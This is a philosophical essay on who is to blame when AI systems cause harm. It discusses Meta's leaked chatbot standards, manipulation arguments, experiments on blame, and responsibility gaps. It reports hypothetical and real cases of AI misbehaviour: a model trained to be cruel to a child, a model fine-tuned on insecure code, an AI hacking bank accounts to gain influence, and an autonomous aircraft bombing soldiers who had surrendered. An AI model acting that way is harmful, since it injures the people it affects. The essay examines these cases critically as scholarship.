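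The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages and set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. It allowed a bot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to praise a child's looks, but prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. The document also noted that the standards did not necessarily describe ideal or even preferable answers.

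Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the examples "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that such conversations should never have been allowed. He said Meta's policies prohibited content that sexualises children, but admitted that the company had enforced them inconsistently. Meta removed the examples only after Reuters asked about them, and it declined to release the revised document.

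Nobody at OpenAI or FoloToy is known to have approved the answer about the knives, but somebody at Meta considered a particular kind of conversation with a child and wrote that it was acceptable. On Hilbert's scale, that is fairly specific intent at the training layer, and it rules out Cora's excuse that the question never came up. Stone's word "erroneous" may be accurate for some of the people who signed, since an executive can approve 200 pages without reading every example, but it can hardly be accurate for whoever drafted the example.

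Permitting something is still different from aiming at it. Nothing in the published passages suggests that anyone at Meta wanted children to come to harm, so Ada is the wrong comparison. Ben is closer, but whether that comparison fits depends on whether the decision-makers knew of the danger.

According to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), internal documents in a lawsuit by the state of New Mexico show that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, approved letting minors use chatbot companions after safety staff had warned that the chatbots could engage in sexual interactions. Newsmax's *Meta CEO Zuckerberg OK'd Sex-Talking Bots for Minors* (2026) quotes some of the messages. In January 2024 the head of child safety policy, Ravi Sinha, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to market to adults romantic companions that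 posed as minors. In March an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, but that the managers in charge of the chatbots had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg.

If these accounts are accurate, people at Meta had seen a risk to minors and said so, which makes recklessness a more plausible charge than negligence. Stone accused the state of "cherry-picking" and pointed out that the same documents show Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create underage characters for romance. IBTimes UK's *Judge Fines Meta $567M Over AI Sex Simulations Involving Children* reports that a judge has since ordered Meta to strengthen its chatbot safeguards and that the company plans to appeal the ruling.

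The documents cited in the January filing include no message written by Zuckerberg. The filing's account of what he wanted and knew comes from a meeting summary and from employees repeating what others had told them, so it is better evidence of the warnings the company received than of his knowledge or intent.

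## Does the designer's intent lessen the machine's own blame?

Suppose a machine could deserve blame. Ada, the toymaker who wants children to get hurt, now trains her own model and rewards it for cruelty. Cora trains one on data she never checked, and it turns out cruel by accident. By coincidence, the two models are identical in every parameter. Each model, speaking through a toy bear, tells a crying five-year-old that nobody will ever like her.

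Ada is plainly guiltier than Cora. It is much less obvious whether being made cruel on purpose makes Ada's model less guilty than Cora's. Philosophers have long disagreed about the similar question of whether people would be responsible for actions that someone else had designed them to take.

### Two men whom others made

Their disagreement is part of a larger one about determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature leave only one way for events to unfold. The philosopher Derk Pereboom tries to refute compatibilists, who think people could be responsible even in such a world, with four stories about a Professor Plum, who kills a Ms White for his own advantage. In every story Plum acts on his own desires, responds to reasons and is capable of taking moral considerations into account, so he meets the conditions that compatibilists usually set. The stories differ in why he reasons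 so selfishly:

1. Neuroscientists alter the states of his brain with radio-like technology.
2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life.
3. His family and community trained him rigorously as a child.
4. He had a normal upbringing in a deterministic world.

Pereboom's premises are that Plum is not responsible in story 1 and that no story differs from the next in a way that matters to responsibility. It follows that Plum isn't responsible in story 4 either. In that story he is an ordinary man who meets all the compatibilists' conditions for responsibility, so those conditions can't be enough. Pereboom thinks the best explanation for all four verdicts is that causes beyond Plum's control determined what he did.

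John Danaher, a philosopher writing for IEET, finds it hard to see how anyone could freely will a decision that a device in their brain produced. He thinks the critical premise is that manipulation is no different from ordinary causes, and Pereboom defends it with the four stories.

Alfred Mele's zygote argument, from his book *Free Will and Luck* (2006), needs only one story. A goddess called Diana assembles a fertilised egg, or zygote, inside a woman named Mary. Diana knows the state of her deterministic universe and all its laws. She can therefore work out that this zygote will grow into a man, Ernie, who will do a certain thing in thirty years' time after thinking it over carefully. She wants what his act will bring about, so she puts the atoms together in exactly that way. Ernie grows up with excellent self-control, and nobody ever interferes with him. The argument has two premises and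 a conclusion:

1. Because of the way Diana made his zygote, Ernie is not free and not responsible for anything.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no significant difference between the way his zygote came to exist and the way any normal zygote does in a deterministic universe.
3. So nobody in a deterministic universe is free or responsible.

Mele doesn't claim to have proved this, but the argument keeps him from endorsing compatibilism. He also hesitates to say that Diana manipulates Ernie, because strictly speaking people can only manipulate something that already exists. Ada is in Diana's position if she trains her model from scratch. The researchers who trained GPT-4o on insecure code were more like Plum's neuroscientists, because they altered a model that already behaved acceptably.

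Mickelson objects that Mele's conclusion doesn't follow if it means that Ernie is unfree because of determinism. Ernie may instead be unfree because he had no say in how he was made, which philosophers call constitutive luck. He would have had no say in a universe with some randomness either. If this explanation is right, nobody is free or responsible in any universe. Random sampling wouldn't make a chatbot free or responsible either, because it had no part in setting the probabilities it samples from.

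### Is the designed agent responsible after all?

Compatibilists have two main replies. The hard-line reply accepts that the designed agent is as responsible as anyone else. John Martin Fischer defends it in *Zygote Argument Remixed*, where an ordinary couple, John and Mary, take over Diana's role. Suppose they conceive Ernie without thinking about what he will do at thirty. A compatibilist would hold him responsible for what he does then. If they had instead conceived him intending that he do it, Fischer thinks their intention would be "completely irrelevant" to Ernie's responsibility, since it is a fact about his parents' minds thirty years earlier.

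The same reply works for Plum if one reads the stories in reverse order. A compatibilist who thinks the normal Plum of story 4 is responsible, and who finds no relevant difference between one story and the next, can conclude that the Plum with the altered brain is responsible too. Many people find this conclusion very hard to believe. Defenders sometimes point to novels and films, in which a manipulated character can seem responsible once the audience knows him and sees his choices from his point of view.

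The soft-line reply is that the stories do differ somewhere. Demetriou (2010), who also publishes as Mickelson, defends it in *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument*. Buckareff, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, places the difference in story 1. He argues that when the causes of an act run through somebody else's interference, the act is not an exercise of Plum's own agency at all. This explains why Plum is excused in story 1 but not in story 4. It doesn't excuse Ernie, because Diana doesn't interfere with him after she makes him.

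On a broader version of the soft-line reply, whether someone is to blame depends partly on how he acquired his values. Two burns may look exactly alike, yet only one caused by the sun is a sunburn. Similarly, two people may have the same values and reason in the same way, but one developed his values over a lifetime, while a team of scientists implanted the other's last night. On this view, the second man's values are not his own, so he isn't to blame for acting on them.

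That seems right about the man whose values the scientists replaced. Ernie's case is harder, because he had no earlier values for Diana to replace. Nobody else chooses their starting character either, and Ernie had thirty years to question his. If his history excuses him, the reason must be that a character designed by a planner is less a person's own than one produced by genes and chance.

Some compatibilists accept this. They think Diana's intention, together with her power to carry it out, sets Ernie apart from everyone else in his universe. One reason to agree is that intentions make results harder to avoid. If the zygote had been slightly different and would have produced a kinder man, Diana would have noticed and corrected it. Likewise, Ada would have kept training her model until it was cruel, whereas Cora might have ended up with a pleasant one if she had happened to download different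 data. But this concerns which model would have existed, and it isn't clear why that should affect what a particular model could have said to the child.

### What each answer implies for the two models

| View | Ada's model, cruel on purpose | Cora's model, cruel by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Pereboom: causes beyond an agent's control rule out blame | Not to blame | Not to blame |
| Hard-line reply: the maker's intention is irrelevant | To blame | To blame |
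| History matters: an agent needs values of its own | Probably not to blame | Probably not to blame |
| A planner's effective intention excuses | Less to blame, or not at all | To blame |

The last view is the only one under which a model is less to blame if a designer deliberately made it that way than if blind causes did. The other views differ on nearly everything else, but under each of them the designer's intent makes no difference to the model's blame.

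The verdicts in the third row depend on what counts as having values of one's own. Both models got their cruelty from training, and an ordinary chatbot's weights stay fixed after that. Ernie had thirty years to examine critically what he started with, and the chatbot has had nothing comparable, so a historicist has more reason to excuse the models than Ernie. A future system that kept learning and revised its aims over years might lose this excuse, whatever its maker had wanted.

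Ada might also buy Cora's model because it is cruel, instead of training her own. Her intention would then have played no part in making the model cruel. Anyone who thinks Ada's intention excuses the model she trained would have to say that it doesn't excuse the one she bought, although the two models are identical and she uses them in the same way.

None of these views makes Ada any less guilty. A woman who hires a killer is no less to blame because the killer is also to blame, and she has no better excuse if the killer turns out to be insane. If a machine could deserve blame, it could do so without reducing its maker's blame.

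### How people judge the manipulated

Both arguments start from the premise that Plum or Ernie is not responsible, which readers are supposed to accept. Psychologists have tested whether people do judge this way and which facts about the manipulator affect their judgement.

In *Manipulating morality* (2015), Phillips and Shaw had 78 American adults read about a country whose government destroys farm machinery and burns food stores. Hungry industrial workers then raid a village, stealing food and killing people. In half the versions of the story, the government did this because it wanted the workers to attack. In the others, it destroyed the food by mistake. The workers didn't know of any plot. Participants rated how much blame the workers deserved, with 7 as the highest rating. The average was 4.35 when the government had planned the raid and 5.32 when it hadn't.

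A second study, with 334 people, kept the plot and changed only which village the workers attacked. The workers' blame rating was 3.89 when they raided the village the government had in mind and 4.27 when they raided a different one. The government's rating was about 6 in both cases. The difference in the workers' ratings is small, but it is hard to explain except by whether their actions matched the government's plan.

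Phillips and Shaw tested whether people blame the workers less because they have a fixed amount of blame to divide and give more of it to a scheming government. They used four different stories, with 189 participants and then another 405. The lower blame was explained by how far participants thought the manipulator had *made* the others act, not by how badly they thought the manipulator had behaved. In a last study of 300 people, participants said that the workers' circumstances had caused the raid to much the same degree in both versions, but they were more inclined to say that the government had made the workers do it in the version where the government had planned the raid.

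This evidence for the causal explanation is only suggestive, because the ratings came from the same people in one sitting. Someone who first decided to go easy on the workers might then say that the government had made them do it. Phillips and Shaw tested for this order in one study, and the effect fell just short of significance.

To reduce the other person's blame, the manipulator's intention also has to concern that person's act. Phillips and Shaw discuss an earlier experiment in which a wife gives her sick husband an overdose and an ambulance centre then ignores the emergency call. Her wish to kill him did not reduce how much people blamed the centre, presumably because she had not planned for it to ignore the call. Ada did plan for her model to be cruel, so her case is closer to the government's.

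### The pill and the pigeon

Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, tested the components of manipulation separately in seven experiments, each with 480 participants. In one of their six stories, a tourist at the top of a skyscraper drops a pill into the coffee of a businessman at an outdoor café. The drug makes the businessman desperate to kill someone, so he jumps up and knocks the table into a stranger, who hits his head and dies. In the version without a manipulator, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman would rather kill someone than be scalded.

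Participants rated the businessman's moral responsibility, free will, blame and causal role from 1 to 7, and Murray and Lombrozo averaged the four ratings. Across all six stories, agents in the businessman's position scored 3.52 with the mind-controlling tourist and 5.74 with the pigeon.

The other experiments added one feature at a time. The ratings did not change significantly when the tourist was a human being, dropped the nut on purpose, or foresaw the businessman's reaction. Three further features lowered the ratings. The table gives the averages for agents who, like the businessman, meant to kill.

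| Feature added | Rating without it | Rating with it |
|---|---|---|
| The manipulator wants the other person to act | 5.83 | 5.47 |
| The manipulator also wants the victim to die | 5.44 | 4.87 |
| The manipulator uses mind control instead of changing the person's surroundings | 5.42 | 3.63 |

Murray and Lombrozo call the last feature bypassing, because the manipulator bypasses the person's normal ways of reasoning and forming desires. Only bypassing lowered the average rating below 4, the middle of the scale, which means that people on the whole denied that the businessman was responsible.

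They think this is a problem for Pereboom. If the manipulation in his first premise doesn't involve bypassing, most people will hold the manipulated man responsible, and the premise fails. If it does, the second premise fails, because determinism by itself doesn't bypass anyone's reasoning. In a deterministic world, people's decisions still depend on what they believe and want. Pereboom can answer that survey participants may have missed what the cases have in common, which his series of stories is meant to bring out.

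Ernie's reasoning works normally, so these results suggest that people would hold him responsible. Cova's *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start* concludes that ordinary intuitions about zygote cases don't support Mele's argument. But ordinary judgement only partly supports the hard-liners. In three experiments, Taylor and Maranges's *Are the folk historicists about moral responsibility?* (2020) found that a substantial number of people did not attribute responsibility to agents with a history of manipulation.

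Training a model looks more like the pill than the nut, because it changes the model's weights directly and gives the model no reason to prefer cruelty. An instruction at the start of a conversation is more like the nut, since it changes what the model has to respond to. If people judged machines as they judge the businessman, they should excuse a model Ada trained to be cruel more readily than one she only told to be cruel.

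But Cora's training changed her model's numbers just as directly, so bypassing alone can't distinguish the two models. The closest evidence is a 2013 study by Adam Feltz, which Murray and Lombrozo summarise. He found that a brain tumour reduced people's judgements of responsibility significantly less than an intentional manipulator did. So many people would probably excuse Ada's model more than Cora's, even though three of the four views in the earlier table treat them alike.

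### How people judge machines

Those experiments all concerned people under somebody else's influence. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, tested whether people blame the machine itself. In their scenarios, a human, a group or an AI-driven robot knowingly risked substantial harm, which either occurred or didn't. The 513 participants blamed all three agents to fairly similar degrees, and attributed recklessness and a desire to harm to them about equally. When given the option, participants were unwilling to say that the robot only "knew" in a manner of speaking.

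Oddly, people blamed artificial agents less when the harm happened than when it didn't. Stuart and Kneer suspect that participants saw a risk of letting the responsible humans off once there was real damage. *How Humans Judge Machines* reaches a different conclusion from dozens of experiments in the United States, finding that people judge humans mainly by their intentions and machines mainly by their outcomes. By that rule, a robot should get more blame for a bad result. The two findings may depend on the stories and questions used, but they are a reason not to rely heavily on any single experiment.

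*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) comes closer to Ada's case. Participants in Britain and the United States read about an AI system that hacks into bank accounts, and rated the system and its user separately on a scale from 0 to 100. In the first study, 50 people read that the user had asked only for money and the system had picked the method. They gave the system 78 for blame and the user 45. A second study, with about 160 people, varied how much the user had decided.

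| What the user decided | Blame for the AI system | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| To make money, and to do it by hacking | 47 | 87 |
| Only to make money | 74 | 50 |
| Neither; the system wanted money to gain influence | 73 | 49 |

The machine therefore received about a third less blame when the user had criminal intentions. But the user who ordered the hacking also left the system less to decide, so the study can't separate the effect of the user's intent from the effect of control. Carro and Lagnado think the machine's apparent lack of autonomy better explains the difference. In a third study they swapped the roles, so that an AI system gave the orders and a person did the hacking. People who hacked on explicit orders scored 87 for blame, against 94 for those who thought of it themselves, so obeying orders reduced blame much less for people than for machines.

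A fourth study added the developer. In one version, the company learned from its own tests that the system could attack banks but released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, it never ran the tests. These roughly match Ben's fault and Cora's, and a criminal lawyer would call the first worse. Participants did not differ significantly between the two versions in how much they blamed the company or saw it as causing the harm. The user also differed, with a criminal in the first version and someone with an innocent aim in the second, so the comparison is imperfect. It still suggests that people may draw fewer distinctions among companies than the *Model Penal Code* does.

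Studies that let people explain their answers show that they divide blame in different ways. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), some participants held the programmer guilty of whatever the technology did. Others thought the person using the AI had been negligent or stupid, for instance by arguing with it when they could have walked away, and found the AI's behaviour more funny than bad. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), on chatbots' apologies, reports that many participants distinguished between the code, the programmer and the company when asked who was responsible for an error.

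### Does blaming the machine help the company?

If blame were a fixed quantity, blaming a machine more would mean blaming someone else less. Phillips and Shaw found no sign of such a trade-off between human agents. Carro and Lagnado found a partial one: when they introduced the developer, ratings of the user fell, while those of the AI system hardly changed. People seem to have weighed the two humans' parts against each other and judged the machine separately.

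This doesn't directly show whether blaming the machine changes how much people blame the company, because Carro and Lagnado added the company to the story, not the machine. Other evidence suggests that people still consider the makers. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), Lima and colleagues ran three studies with 1,153 participants and found that considerations of fairness and harmfulness increased blame towards designers and users. Whether the AI could be explained didn't affect how much blame anyone received. The experiment on real AI failures is also consistent with this, since the wrongness people saw in the organisation didn't rise, but it didn't fall either.

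The result changes when people have to divide a fixed total. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, 199 Americans acted as jurors. Each judged two of four cases in which generative AI had done harm, and split 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the AI itself. Of the 190 whose answers passed the checks, 69 gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. One of them assigned 65% to a system that had deleted business data, and declined to blame the company separately.

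These participants don't seem to have thought of the AI as a person. How much fault they assigned to it was at most weakly related to how much they thought the AI systems they used could plan or feel.

The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system could not bear legal fault, and asked them to divide the total again. If a juror had blamed the AI only as the company's product, the AI's share should have gone to the company. In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, at least part of its share went to the victim or the user instead. Scaling up the remaining shares explains some of this. A juror who had given 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI could have scaled up the first three in proportion, to about 12%, 47% and 41%. But 26 of the 95 judgements that the researchers could test gave the company a smaller share than scaling would have. One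 juror who had started from the same 10/40/35/15 split lowered the company's share to 30%, despite having an extra 15% to assign, and gave 25% to the victim and 45% to the user.

So blaming a machine can help a company. This is clearest when people must divide 100% of the blame among the parties, and there is little evidence for it when they can blame each party as much as they like. A toymaker accused of selling a cruel bear could benefit if people considered blaming the bear, even if they all later agreed that it wasn't to blame.

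### Evidence about practice

These studies can't settle whether Ada's bear would deserve less blame than Cora's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* describes the traditional objection that no fact about how people think implies anything about how they ought to act. It also describes philosophers who still find psychology useful because it can expose moral judgements that come from an unreliable source.

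The lower blame for the workers may be such a judgement. Participants recognised that hunger had pressed on the workers just as hard whether or not the government had planned it, but they still felt that a government with a plan had made the workers attack. Fischer could say that they imagined a kind of remote control that wasn't there. Someone who thinks Diana's intention excuses Ernie could say that they were right to think living out another person's plan makes a difference. Either of them would expect the averages the study found.

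Participants blamed the robot less when it did actual harm. But it took the same risk and knew the same things whether or not it did harm, so the difference can hardly measure what its choice deserved. If Stuart and Kneer are right about the reason, participants were using blame to keep attention on the people behind the robot. That may be sensible, but it would make their ratings a poor guide to the robot's guilt.

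Surveys count for more against an argument that relies on a supposedly obvious verdict. If most people hold a manipulated man responsible unless someone has bypassed his reasoning, Pereboom and Mele can't defend their first premises as obvious. They need a reason to think the majority is mistaken. There may well be one, since participants typically read a paragraph or two on a website and gave their first impression. Murray and Lombrozo also excluded between 121 and 202 people from each experiment for reasons such as failing simple questions about the story. A philosopher who has spent years thinking about Ernie could have noticed something the participants missed, or could have grown so used to him that the verdict no longer seems strange.

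## Can a machine do harm for which nobody is responsible?

If a machine can't deserve blame, and the people who made it neither wanted nor expected the harm it did, there may be nobody to blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, where blame seems due for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for it. If such gaps exist, FoloToy might be able to say that the bear's answer about the knives was nobody's fault.

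### Matthias's argument from control

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) introduced the term and starts with how people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. Someone who burns down a house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. A product's instructions, written or implied, describe what it will do, and so transfer control from the manufacturer to the user. Sometimes neither has control. For example, a technician steering a vehicle on Mars with a 20-minute signal delay isn't to blame if it falls into a hole during a sandstorm.

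Matthias argues that learning machines make such cases common. With one step added, the argument runs as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives.
2. A learning machine follows rules that its maker did not write, often cannot read, and may not be able to keep fixed.
3. So neither the maker nor the operator can predict or prevent some of the things it does.
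4. So neither of them is responsible for those things.
5. The machine isn't responsible for them either.
6. So nobody is.

Matthias doesn't argue for the fifth step, which needs an argument such as Véliz's or Keshet's.

In one of his examples, Matthias imagines a later version of AIBO, the robot dog Sony began selling in 1999. This version adjusts its own walk. It learns that galloping saves battery power, gallops around the apartment, and injures a small child. Nobody at Sony programmed it to gallop, and the parents only switched it on.

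He argues that programmers lose control by degrees. In a conventional program, the programmer writes every line and can find the faulty one. A neural network stores what it has learned in a mass of numbers, so its maker can only test it and watch what it does. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and favours those that earn a reward, so it has to make mistakes to improve. If it keeps learning after it is sold, its maker can't even test the version that customers end up with.

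Kumma fits only part of this description. Nobody can find the knife answer by inspecting GPT-4o's weights, but those weights don't change while the bear talks to a child. So FoloToy could have tested the same model its customers would use, at least until OpenAI updated it.

The argument is weakest at the fourth step. In a footnote, Matthias considers a maker who knows that 97% of its lifts run close to their best. He dismisses such figures because they don't guarantee that a given lift will work. But people are often responsible for risks that they know only as statistics. Ben was reckless to sell 100,000 bears after seeing the dangerous answers, even though he couldn't have known which child would get hurt.

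Matthias allows in another footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling risky lifts without a proper warning, but he treats this as a separate point. It matters a good deal to the injured person, who wants to know whether anyone did wrong, not whether anyone foresaw the precise accident. Matthias also argues that society can't do without learning machines in traffic control or medical diagnosis. That may be so, but the argument doesn't extend to a talking bear, which families can do without.

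### Sparrow's autonomous weapons

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would be charged with war crimes, so Sparrow asks who should be charged when an AI does it.

The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the weapon might choose the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk. If the weapon learns from experience, Sparrow thinks blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

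The next candidate for responsibility is the commanding officer. An officer who orders an artillery strike is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place, and Sparrow accepts the same reasoning for the weapons that existed in 2007. He thinks holding the officer responsible becomes unfair once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders no longer determine what it does.

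Sparrow doubts that any machine will itself be responsible. He holds that to be responsible is to be a fit object of punishment, and that punishment requires suffering. The suffering would have to be real enough that people would feel they had wronged the machine if it turned out to be innocent. If a machine could suffer in this way, sending it to war would risk the life of something that mattered morally, and armies wanted robots in order to avoid that risk.

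Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons. He argues that a just war requires somebody to answer for each death, because killing people when nobody will answer for it treats them like vermin. Using the weapons would be unfair either to the dead, if nobody answers for them, or to the officer who is held responsible for something he could not control.

Sparrow's reasoning assumes that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. The woman who hires a killer is a counterexample. So is his own comparison with child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commander's control but too young to bear full blame. When a ten-year-old with a rifle shoots a villager, people blame the commander for arming the child.

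### Punishment, explanation and prevention

A gap in responsibility may leave a victim without compensation, without an explanation, or without anyone to punish. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, thinks compensation is fairly easy to arrange, through insurance or rules that don't require fault, but punishment is harder. He cites evidence that people who punish try to match the penalty to what the wrongdoer deserves, even when they say they care more about deterrence. As robots cause more harm, people will look for somebody who deserves punishment. Robots can't deserve it, and Danaher thinks their makers often won't either, because a person has to be at least grossly negligent to deserve it.

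A "retribution gap" arises when people want to punish someone for a harm but nobody deserves punishment. Danaher concedes that a strict believer in retribution would see no gap, since nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. But he worries that people left with this unmet desire may punish a scapegoat or lose faith in the law. Companies may also learn to shift blame to the machine. In one experiment he describes, people held a delivery robot more responsible the more autonomous it was, and less responsible if it explained what it was doing. A company that wanted people to blame its robot would therefore have a reason to build one that doesn't explain its actions.

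In *Fawlty Towers*, Basil Fawlty thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. Danaher grants that people might find some satisfaction in treating robots this way, but they would only be tricking themselves. The alternative is to weaken the desire for retribution, and *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) argues that the intuitions behind it don't deserve the trust people place in them. If that is right, a society faced with robot accidents that are nobody's fault would do better to change its expectations than to look harder for someone to blame.

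*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) divides the problem differently. The last column of this table applies the paper's four gaps to Kumma, with some invented details.

| Gap | What is missing | With a talking bear |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for the harm | Nobody could reasonably have predicted the answer |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their part to one another | An engineer can't tell the parents why the model named the drawer |
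| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to citizens | A state nursery hands out bears and can't say how anyone tested them |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to do it | Each company assumes that the other is checking what the bear tells children |

Matthias and Sparrow wrote mainly about culpability. The Kumma case looks more like a gap in active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm. OpenAI's policies left it to deployers to keep minors safe, and FoloToy put the bear on sale without catching an answer that one plain question would have revealed. Such a gap doesn't excuse anybody, since people who fail to notice that prevention is their job may well be to blame for not noticing.

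### Is there really a gap?

Daniel Tigard denies that machines create responsibility gaps in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. According to Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Tigard poses a dilemma. If people can trace the harm to a responsible human, there is no gap. If they can't, the machine isn't a fit target of blame either, and nobody has grounds to demand that someone take the blame.

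Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *The risks of autonomous machines*. They think that nobody is to blame for some harms, and that blame for the rest falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers, regulators and others who let the machine be riskier than it should have been. In their view, the real problem is a gap in control, not in responsibility.

Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, reports that Peter Königs accepts that autonomous robots create responsibility gaps but denies that the gaps need to trouble anyone. Champagne replies that a gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This is a point about the word "gap", and Königs could choose another word. He would still need to explain why a victim's family should accept that no one is to blame.

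The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, as summarised by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, compare robots to bridges. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everybody involved took reasonable care, and people accept this in order to have bridges. Simpson and Müller would accept robots on similar terms if using them reduces the total risk, keeps the risk to each person as small as possible, and keeps failures to the lowest rate technically feasible.

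Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this assumes an answer to the hardest question, which is what counts as reasonable care for an AI system. Engineers have much less experience with chatbots in toys than with bridges. The objection is strong for the unusual failures but weak for Kumma, because even without an agreed standard, it is clear that the maker of a children's toy should test how it answers a few questions about knives.

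A simpler answer to Matthias is that a maker is at fault for releasing a machine nobody can control. Danaher finds this unfair, because the maker may have taken every reasonable precaution and the machine may do much good. He is right that it would be unfair as a blanket rule, since it would condemn the makers of a self-driving car that killed far fewer people than human drivers do. But unpredictability can still count against the maker, because someone who can't foresee what a product will do has a reason to test it longer, sell it to fewer people, or keep it away from those who can't protect themselves.

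On this narrower view, most alleged responsibility gaps disappear. The maker is responsible for an earlier decision, made when there was still time to test or wait, just as a drunk driver who can no longer steer is responsible for having got into the car. A gap remains only where the earlier decision was reasonable too.

### Many hands and the nearest human

Even if somebody at a company made a bad decision, it may be hard to say who. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. A large organisation can do serious harm through small contributions from many people, none of whom did anything very wrong or knew what the others were doing. The ferry company whose sloppiness sank the *Herald of Free Enterprise* is an example from outside AI.

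Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think AI makes the problem worse because it adds contributors and makes their contributions harder to trace. A toy bear's answer about knives could depend on a rater who preferred helpful replies, an engineer who copied an old set of instructions, and a manager who moved the launch forward. Each might reasonably say that somebody else decided what the bear would say about knives. A company can prevent some of this by naming, before the launch, one person who must approve what the toy tells children and has the power to delay the launch.

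*Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) describes the same dispersal of responsibility when language models give advice. It cites a study in which participants compared ChatGPT's answers to 50 personal dilemmas with those of newspaper columnists. They rated ChatGPT's advice as more balanced, empathetic and helpful, but still preferred to consult a human about their own problems. If a columnist gives terrible advice, the columnist and the editor can be held responsible. Bertina and Shakeri argue that chatbot users feel they have an adviser, while responsibility is spread over the model's designers, the company providing the service, regulators and the users themselves.

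Complaints can go unanswered because responsibility is spread over twenty people, but those people are still responsible for the harm. A harm for which nobody is to blame also differs from one for which somebody is to blame but outsiders can't find out who. The second problem requires better records rather than a new theory of responsibility. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the existing concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be replaced by two narrower ones.

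When it is unclear who is responsible for a harm, people often blame whoever was closest to it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human operator of an automated system may take the blame and protect the company and its technology, despite having had little control over what happened. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, but not the company. She was at fault, but Uber had designed a job that required a person to watch a machine do nearly everything right for hours and react within seconds when it made a mistake.

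With a talking toy, the nearest humans are the parents. The mock jurors who had to reassign an AI system's share of fault often moved part of it to the victim or the user, and parents should expect to be blamed in the same way. Asking parents where they were is easy and sometimes fair, but it draws attention away from what the toy said.

### Answering for harm without being at fault

Perhaps people can owe something for a harm even if they don't deserve blame for it. Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* begins with Alexa's advice about the penny and argues that such cases involve too many responsible people, not too few.

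Kiener relies on an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame him, but it would be appalling if he shrugged and called it bad luck. Kiener thinks the driver is answerable to the parents. They may ask him what happened and whether he took care, and he has to reply, even if all he can say is that he did his best and failed.

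Kiener thinks someone is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if they didn't neglect that duty. He supports this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's point that a reason still applies after someone fails to act on it. A father who promised his children a day at the beach and couldn't manage it should take them the next day, or at least apologize. Likewise, a driver who had reason to keep pedestrians safe but hit one still has reason to do the next best thing.

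Kiener then adds Carol and Dan. Carol's software makes a car speed up when its sensors detect clear air, and sometimes a brief gap in the fog misleads it. Dan has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres would cause a crash alone, but together they do. Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash, because one person's responsibility doesn't shrink when someone else is responsible too. By the same reasoning, neither OpenAI nor FoloToy could dismiss the parents by pointing out that the other had contributed.

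Kiener's answerability gives the parents an explanation and perhaps an apology, which is much of what moral accountability requires. It won't satisfy people who want a culprit, since it doesn't imply that anyone did wrong. Answering could also become too easy. A dozen employees might each say sincerely that they had done their best, and the bear might be no safer afterwards.

Others want people to take responsibility voluntarily. Trystan Goetze argues that computing professionals are so entangled with what they build that they should take responsibility for it, somewhat as parents apologize for a child's behaviour. Nyholm and Lang argue that medical AI whose workings nobody can inspect does create responsibility gaps, and that the people involved should close them by accepting some responsibility for outcomes they aren't to blame for. If they do, using such systems can be permissible. But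 a company with good lawyers will rarely volunteer, and the least scrupulous company has the most to gain from refusing. A rule that companies must accept responsibility before they can sell the product would avoid this.

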